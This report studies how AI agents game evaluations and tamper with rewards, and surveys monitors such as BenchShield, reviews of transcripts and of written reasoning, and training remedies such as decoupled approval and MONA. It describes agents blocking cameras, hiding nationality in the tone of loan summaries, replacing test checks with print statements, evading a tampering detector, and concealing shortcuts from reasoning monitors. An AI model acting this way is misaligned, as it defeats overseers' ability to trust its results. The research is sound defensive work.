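BenchShield gives each run one of four verdicts, separate from the task result, so a run can pass the tests and still count as a violation.

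| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Checked | The run and its records satisfy every check |
| Route exposed | The task has an open route, but nothing shows that the agent used it |
| Agent violation | The records show that the agent tried or used a forbidden route |
| Inconclusive | Evidence is missing or contradictory, or the set-up is one that BenchShield doesn't support |

The second verdict protects honest agents from blame for a badly designed task. The fourth keeps the monitor from passing a run by default. If an unrecognised event could affect the score, the monitor returns "inconclusive", never "checked". A failed attempt to cross a boundary still counts as a violation, so the agent that used the sandbox's management program to place its answer in a protected folder committed one even though it scored zero.

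Zheng and colleagues tested the verdicts on 60 tasks where reading the task's files could not settle whether an agent had cheated. They planned three runs per task: the task's own reference solution, an honest attempt made while a way to cheat was open, and a replay of a known exploit. Of the 180 planned runs, 36 could not be set up or started, leaving 144.

| Type of run | Checked | Route exposed | Agent violation | Inconclusive |
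|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution (34) | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest attempt with an open route (50) | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit (60) | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 of the 144 runs (87.5%), and 121 of those verdicts were right (96%). It did not label any exploit "checked". Without the reference solutions, which were the easy part of the test, 87 of 92 verdicts were right (about 95%).

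#### Honest runs with the wrong verdict

BenchShield labelled three honest runs as violations in this test, where more than a third of the runs were exploits. Exploits could be far rarer in ordinary use, and false labels would then make up a larger share of the violations it reports. Suppose an evaluator monitors 1,000 runs on tasks with an open route, and 20 of them involve an exploit. At the rates in the table, BenchShield would label about 17 of the exploits and about 59 of the 980 honest runs as violations, so more than three-quarters of the runs it labelled as violations would be honest.

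That estimate is rough, because three errors in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. But even at 1%, there would be about ten false accusations for the 17 correct ones. A violation verdict therefore justifies having a person review the run, but not disqualifying the model automatically. The 18 inconclusive runs need attention too, because dropping them would remove eight of the 60 exploits from the results.

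#### What the transcript leaves out

The transcript of a run records what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned, but not how the test software built the grader's inputs, where it read the score, or whether a crash was scored as a pass.

A reviewer who had only the transcript would take the Lean agent's abandoned edit for successful tampering and would miss the robot program's damage, which happened after the transcript ended. Zheng and colleagues labelled their collection by hand, and they could tell which attempts had no effect on the grader only because the grader's output and the reward records were still available.

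An edit history can also be useful. In the robot case, one of the agent's revisions left the movement planning unchanged and fixed only the code that located the grader's robot model, which is hard to explain as an accident.

To test how well a transcript alone reveals exploits, Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task description, transcript and result for each run in a separate sample from 26 tasks. The model was right 36% of the time on average. By majority vote over three tries, it missed 65% of the runs with exploits and flagged 62.5% of those without.

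The gap between 36% and 96% probably overstates the value of the extra records. The two figures come from different samples, and the transcript reader had to answer every time, while BenchShield could decline. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so missing evidence can't fully explain the transcript reader's 36%. The model may have defined an exploit differently from the people who labelled the runs.

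#### Cost and remaining dependence

BenchShield's check of the recorded events takes under two minutes and needs no language model. The full procedure, which includes the reviewing models, costs $5 to $10 per run. An evaluator with 1,000 runs could use the event check on all of them and the full procedure only on flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. BenchShield also seals the evidence from each run, so the evaluator can later apply an improved checking program to old runs without repeating them.

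BenchShield's monitor isn't fully independent of the system it monitors. It relies on the host machine and the container software to report correctly, and it reconstructs the agent's actions from the stream of tool calls because it can't record activity inside the container. In the evaluation, all the reviewing models ran on Claude Opus 5. They received different evidence, but a mistake typical of that model could affect all of them. BenchShield also works only with benchmarks that somebody has converted to BenchFlow, the test software it extends.

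### Getting more from transcripts

Many evaluators have only transcripts, but a careful review of them is far better than none. CAISI found the cheating in its own logs this way, and its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (November 2025) explains what made the review work.

People can't read every run, and spot checks tend to miss rare behaviour, so CAISI used language models for the first pass and set them to flag too many runs rather than too few. A reviewer model might flag every internet search, or every success that differs from the expected solution. People then examine the flagged runs and tighten the criteria. If 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a person who reads 100 runs at random will find about two of them. If a model flags 95% of the runs with cheating and 10% of the rest, the person has 117 runs to read, and 19 of those involve cheating.

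Several changes made the reviewer models more reliable:

- They were poor at working out from the transcript whether a run had succeeded, so CAISI told them.
- On the hacking puzzles, they often mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts until CAISI gave them the intended solution.
- They did best with concrete examples, for each benchmark, of what to flag and what to leave alone.
- Clearer rules in the agent's own instructions reduced false alarms, since the reviewers then had a definite standard to apply.

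This may help explain the 36% result. The model in that test had the outcome but, as far as the paper describes, not the intended solution or a set of examples. A transcript reader given both would probably have done better, although it still couldn't have seen what the grader received.

CAISI also combines the scores of several reviewer models. Their disagreements show which rules are unclear, and one model's occasional error has less effect on the combined score. The calculation for sensors applies here too, so models from different developers should add more than several copies of one model. To help the people who check the results, CAISI suggests having the reviewer models give the number of the suspicious message. It also suggests keeping those people's labels to test later versions of the system.

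When violations are rare, CAISI suggests that evaluators may find and discard the runs in which they occurred. This can inflate the score by removing those runs from the denominator, as the support agent's false duplicates did. When violations are frequent, CAISI advises marking those runs as failures, which is the more cautious choice for rare violations too.

### When the monitor reads the model's reasoning

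Current models often write out their reasoning before they act. This text, known as the chain of thought, can reveal a plan that the actions alone would not. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI reports that a monitor with access to the reasoning of the company's o3-mini model could be far more effective at finding reward hacking in coding tasks than one that had access only to actions and outputs. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini. This is encouraging because an evaluator may not have a monitor as capable as the newest agent.

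The monitored system still writes the reasoning itself, so the reasoning doesn't meet the first criterion of independence. It is useful only while the model has no incentive to tailor it to the monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

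A training run at Google showed one way that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training put direct pressure on that reasoning. The model's use of shortcut-related terms fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

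Features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). A monitor that only counted suspicious phrases would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards, so it wasn't a planned experiment. In a similar run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run. At the end of the first run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning was still worthwhile, but reasoning that mentioned no shortcut had become much weaker evidence of honest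 work.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic has accidentally put pressure similar to Google's on its models' reasoning more than once, and that this gives a misleading picture of how well the models behave. Observers might see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude that it was unintended because the reasoning contained no sign of a plan. Later models could partly inherit the effect if developers use the affected models to start their training. The article notes that the immediate damage is limited because Anthropic's case for safety doesn't currently depend much on monitoring the reasoning.

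Developers may also release a model before anyone knows how far to trust its reasoning. Some models can shape what they write in their reasoning when asked to, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. More broadly, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that its tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

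An evaluator who relies on written reasoning should therefore ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised it, including by accident. The evaluator should also compare the monitor's findings from the reasoning with the run records. If suspicious phrases become rarer but the number of forbidden file accesses stays the same, the model has probably only stopped writing about those accesses.

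### What outside evaluators need

A developer that monitors its own model controls the data, the records and the publication of the results, and benefits from a good score. An outside evaluator can correct for this conflict of interest only if it has enough access and money to reach its own conclusions. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on independent external testing for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Readers can judge how much such testing adds only if they know what the testers could see, who chose the cases and who paid.

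To check a score that the developer has already published, an evaluator needs the records behind it as well as access to the model.

| Access | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|
| The full list of runs, including crashes and exclusions | Whether leaving out runs raised the score |
| Transcripts with unedited reasoning | What the agent tried to do |
| The grader's code, its inputs and the source of the score | Whether an attempt affected the result |
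| The test environment's configuration | Whether a route was open, and whether two scores are comparable |
| The training history of the written reasoning | How much the absence of suspicious reasoning is worth |

Shared records have already helped people find problems. The SWE-bench project publishes logs of the runs submitted to its leaderboard, so when somebody discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, outsiders could use those logs to assess the effect on the rankings. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the benchmark with access.

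Some transcripts have to stay private because they would reveal unpublished test questions or commercial secrets. CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset of tasks, or at least the configuration and the review method. The evaluator should choose the subset, or it should be drawn at random in a way both sides can verify, because a developer choosing its own examples could pick favorable ones. When neither side wants to show its material to the other, a secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot may help.

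A private evaluator paid by the developer it tests has a reason to avoid results that would lose it the next contract. Financial auditors have long had the same conflict of interest. The developer and evaluator can reduce it by agreeing on the fee, the scope and the right to publish before anyone sees a result, and by keeping the whole fee independent of the outcome. Funding from someone who wants an accurate answer, such as a group of buyers, an insurer or a government, would be better still.

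AISI and CAISI are government bodies, so they don't need to please a paying client, but any institute that tests models before release depends on developers to provide them. If a developer can withdraw access after an unwelcome report, the institute has a reason not to publish one. An access agreement should therefore cover a fixed period or a fixed set of models, regardless of the findings.

An evaluator's budget also determines how independent its data can be. Attempts in the Reward Hacking Benchmark cost between $5 and $50 each, and a full BenchShield review adds $5 to $10. Running 400 new attempts with full reviews would therefore cost between $4,000 and $24,000, excluding pay for the people who design the tests and read the results. That is a lot for a small non-profit, though not for a large developer. An evaluator that can't afford its own runs has to use the developer's, so it can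 check only what the developer chose to record.

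## Training a system so that tampering earns nothing

Audits and monitoring are meant to detect tampering that a system may already have learned. A developer who uses a score as a training reward can also try to prevent the system from learning it. Reinforcement learning makes an action more frequent when the recorded reward is higher than usual, whether that reward came from good work or from a false record. A system can therefore learn to tamper without planning to cheat, if it happens to tamper often enough for training to reinforce it.

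Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, work out when this happens. Let G be the reward that the system gives up by tampering instead of working, L the amount that a corrupted record adds, and D the extra probability of a corrupted record if the system tampers. Tampering then pays when

D × L > G

If honest work is worth 1 and a corrupted record adds 10, tampering has a higher expected reward than honest work if it succeeds more than one time in ten. Isolating the data makes tampering less likely to succeed. A developer can also change what the training process gives credit for, so that a corrupted record no longer helps the system, however much it adds to the score.

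### Following the arrows from action to reward

To find out whether a training set-up can reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. Input tampering, in which the data stop reflecting the outcome, needs this path:

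action → condition of the sensor → data → reward

Honest work takes a different path:

action → state of the world → data → reward

Both paths end with the same arrow, so a developer can't simply delete it. Without it, honest work would earn nothing either.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that one thing may depend on another. For example, an agent might be able to smear its camera lens but gain nothing by doing so. Ruling out an incentive also requires a diagram that includes every arrow that matters.

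Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid where an agent moves rocks and diamonds by walking into them. It should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in its latest view of the goal area. A special square elsewhere on the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it. The fake diamonds move with the view, and a fifth step on the square clears them all.

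The highest-scoring plan is to step on the special square until all four visible squares show a diamond, then walk to the goal area. This plan doesn't require moving the grid's only real diamond.

### Rewarding the whole history, or what the agent believes

One remedy is to give the reward function the agent's whole history of actions and observations instead of only the latest picture. The function can then account for the agent's four visits to the special square before the diamonds appeared. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable history-based reward exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. In the grid, the function could give a reward only if the agent steps up once, walks right and stops, which pushes the real diamond into place.

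That reward function is useless in practice, because a developer who knew the right moves could program them directly. A useful one has to reward success achieved in ways nobody has listed, and give no reward to any history that involves tampering. It also needs observations that contain information about the task. If the support agent's log never shows whether a refund arrived, a longer log won't help.

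The other remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard, bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world. Many agents plan with a predictive model, which summarises everything they have seen in a belief state. An agent that remembers putting fake diamonds on its lens can still keep track of the real one, and must do so to predict what it will see when the fakes disappear. A reward for believing that a diamond is in the goal area would therefore favour moving the real diamond there.

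This requires several things to hold:

- The reward function must read the belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by entering states that the function misreads.
- Observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task, or the belief state has no reason to represent it.
- The agent must not gain by interfering with its own predictive model. Everitt and colleagues arrange this by having the agent plan as if its current model will stay in use, and they assume that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

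The last condition matters because retraining can change how the model represents its beliefs. One version might represent "90% sure of A, 10% of B" as (0.9, 0.1), and the next might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first version would then encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. An agent that planned for this change could have a reason to prevent its developers from updating the model.

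With a large neural network, the hardest part is reading its beliefs, because its internal state isn't labeled. Roger and colleagues tried something similar by fitting probes to language models, with mixed results. Both remedies are useful mainly for showing what a reward would have to take into account.

### Asking about an action the agent may not have taken

Decoupled approval is easier to build. It replaces the measured outcome with approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its later consequences. Because the rating already covers those consequences, training can teach the system to choose each action to maximise that action's rating, ignoring later ratings.

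Approval alone doesn't prevent tampering, since an action might corrupt its own rating. Uesato and colleagues therefore have the agent draw two actions independently from the same probability distribution. The agent executes one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses the rating only to adjust the probability of the rated action. This resembles asking for approval before acting, but the agent can continue without waiting for the supervisor's answer.

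Suppose the agent can work or tamper. True approval is 1 for work and 0 for tampering, and executing the tampering action adds 10 to the next rating the software records. The agent currently executes each action half the time.

| What the rating concerns | Average recorded rating for work | Average recorded rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The executed action | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| An independently drawn action | 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 | 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |
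| An independently drawn action, when tampering raises only ratings of tampering | 1 | 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

With ordinary feedback, tampering gets an average rating of 10 and work gets 1. With decoupled feedback, the corruption raises both averages by 5, so work gets 6 and tampering gets 5. If the agent executes tampering with probability p, work averages 1 + 10p and tampering averages 10p, so work is always ahead by 1. Larger corruption doesn't change this difference, but it adds noise, so the agent may need many more ratings to learn from.

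The last row shows a case where the method fails. Uesato and colleagues assume that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the supervisor is asked about. This holds for a bug that adds ten points to every rating, but not when a support agent persuades its supervisor that closing difficult tickets is good service, because the persuasion raises the rating of that one action. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. In the example, tampering then scores higher, 5 to 1.

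However, tampering earns a higher average rating than work only if the agent already tampers often. The average rating for tampering is 10p, so work is rated higher while p is below 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some protection remains when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work. The method also can't help if tampering replaces every rating with the same number, because the ratings then contain no information.

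#### A correlation that brings the incentive back

The two draws must also be independent over the whole of training, which is harder to arrange than independence at each moment. Suppose the agent tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% of the time in the second half. At any moment the two draws are independent, but most questions about tampering come from the first half, when the agent was usually tampering too. Over both halves, the agent was tampering 82% of the time when it asked about tampering and 18% of the time when it asked about work. The average ratings become 8.2 for tampering and 2.8 for work.

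Uesato and colleagues found this problem in a version of the method based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Their correction gives more weight to ratings of actions that the agent rarely asks about, much like the inverse-probability weights for missing blood tests. They ran an example 100 times from random starting estimates, using the same ratings and corruption as the table. The agent favoured work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs with the correction, 15 runs without it, and no runs with ordinary approval.

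### What happened in REALab

Uesato and colleagues also tested the method in a messier environment, using REALab, a platform for studying tampering that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues introduced in *REALab* (2020). Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, but REALab stores it in the simulated world as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or carry. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings.

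The task is to collect apples, and small ones are worth 1 each. A large one behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Where two figures appear, the first is for Q-learning and the second is for policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

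| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action | 26% / 18% | 9.5 / 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% / 6% | 11.9 / 13.7 |
| True reward through a channel the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

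Most of the improvement came from rating each action separately, even without decoupling. An agent trained on approval of its executed actions usually collected apples and left distant blocks alone, because walking towards them earned no approval. But it picked up a block if its route took it next to one, and decoupling made a difference in those cases.

The detector's failure supports the advice in the previous section to keep a monitor's verdict out of the reward. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

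These results may make approval look better than it would with human supervisors, because the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true reward and its ratings were far better informed than most people's would be. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions the agent never took, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder. On a second task, where the supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering, agents trained on approval tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling.

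### MONA and tampering that takes several steps

Some tampering needs preparation, such as blocking a camera now to misbehave in front of it later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind address this with *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be, and never on the rewards that later actions bring in. An action that only sets up a later false reward therefore gets no credit unless the overseer judges it useful.

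In the causal diagram, ordinary training has paths from the current action to every later reward, while MONA has paths only to the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Under MONA, the agent can therefore still gain by deceiving the overseer about the current action.

#### The camera experiment

The sensor-tampering test uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so only an agent trained on later rewards has a reason to do it.

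*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data released with the original experiment. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, it cheated in none and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that had always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop.

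The overseer in this test was close to ideal, because its approval came from a computed solution to the intended task. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, which also made cheating more likely. Some settings still gave good performance without cheating.

#### Two experiments with a language model

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass those tests. A separate model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then writing code that returned its input unchanged. Its measured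 reward rose while its score on hidden tests stayed low. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but a higher score on the hidden tests.

The second task was to approve or reject loans without using the applicant's nationality. The model first wrote a summary, which a monitor checked for references to nationality. The model then made its decision from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

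The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary training produced a higher score, although the monitor found almost nothing. The ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and it used that tone in its decision. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

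The model hid nationality in its tone even in a run where the researchers reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake and rewarded mentions of nationality, so the penalty may not have taught it to do this. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start.

#### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA learns only plans that its overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned the move, because no human overseer would have approved it. But they also prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent's expected reward is at least as high as the expert's. This guarantee is of little use to a developer who wants a system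 to find strategies that no expert knows.

The overseer also has to judge plans without seeing how they turn out. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision after each summary, and used the result as the approval. The model cheated again, because the summary's tone could influence the copy too.

This seems to conflict with the shopping study by Liang, Hu and colleagues, in which training a chatbot on ratings given after a simulated outcome made it far more honest. The two results concern different failures. A customer who knows the outcome is harder to mislead with a single reply, but training on outcomes also rewards any earlier step that distorts them. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge plans in advance and handle misleading replies by other means.

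Few organisations have an overseer as good as the one in the camera experiment, so Heath tried replacing it with a model trained on examples. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about learned overseers, because the agent had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million for the original agent, and may not have learned enough to cheat.

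### Newer evidence from language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of older safety tests into text and gave them to language models. One test, Tomato Watering, closely resembles the fake diamonds example. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered.

| Model | Reward the agent sees | Reward for tomatoes really watered |
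|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The prompt showed the models the grid and the available moves but didn't explain the task, so confusion may explain some of the gap. In another test, a model that seemed to accept being switched off had mistaken the switch for an object to collect. To check for confusion in a third test, a boat race, the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct its goal. Its true reward rose from −9 to 22, well below the 48 that the Thinking model reached without being told.

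Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the reward they could see. Training raised that reward but left the true one no better, and sometimes worse. Early in training, the models were competent enough to find a habit that raised the visible reward, and then they stopped exploring. Prompts to explore and finer-grained credit for individual actions didn't fix this. The training runs didn't include Tomato Watering, so they show that training widens the gap between a flawed reward and the true one, but not how quickly a model learns to falsify its data.

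*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a coding model that tampered with its own grader. The model had permission to edit its tests, and during training it replaced their checks with print statements so that the tests always passed. The researchers gave it that permission to study a remedy that works on the model's internal representations, and they acknowledge that restricting the permission would generally be simpler.

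### Removing the incentive or isolating the data

That concession applies to most coding tests. If a developer can put the grader out of reach, as SplitBench does, the agent can't tamper with it whatever its incentives, and nobody has to build a wise overseer. Isolation also works on a model someone else trained, whereas only a model's own developer can change its training. In REALab, the agent with the isolated reward had the highest true score.

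Everitt and colleagues argued in 2021 against relying on isolation alone. They didn't expect it to keep up with growing capabilities, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did escape their test environment. An overlooked hole in the sandbox is less dangerous when the system has nothing to gain from using it.

Isolation also can't always prevent tampering, which Kumar and colleagues point out is hardest to avoid when the feedback comes from the same things the agent has to work with. A robot that stacks crates can be kept away from the computer that scores it, but a support agent has to deal with the customers who provide its feedback. In their example of an AI trading firm, the AI can distort the valuation if the firm's profit depends on assets that are hard to value. The sure way to check is to sell everything, which costs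 money each time.

Removing incentives also leaves gaps. Under both decoupled approval and MONA, the agent can still gain from misleading its supervisor about a single action. Neither guarantees that a model will drop habits it learned elsewhere, since training that stops rewarding tampering doesn't necessarily penalize it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because better monitoring was cheaper and the risks were limited. That advice is worth reconsidering now that agents are much more capable, especially for training runs where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

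A developer can use both approaches on different parts of the same job. For the support agent, the bank's records could supply the reward for refunds, since the agent can't edit them. The agent has to judge whether a ticket is a duplicate, so the developer could base the reward for each proposed label on a supervisor's opinion and leave the resolution rate out of the reward. The agent would then gain nothing by shortening the list of tickets. It could still gain by making a false duplicate label look convincing, so the supervisor should see the customer's original messages and not the agent's summary of them.
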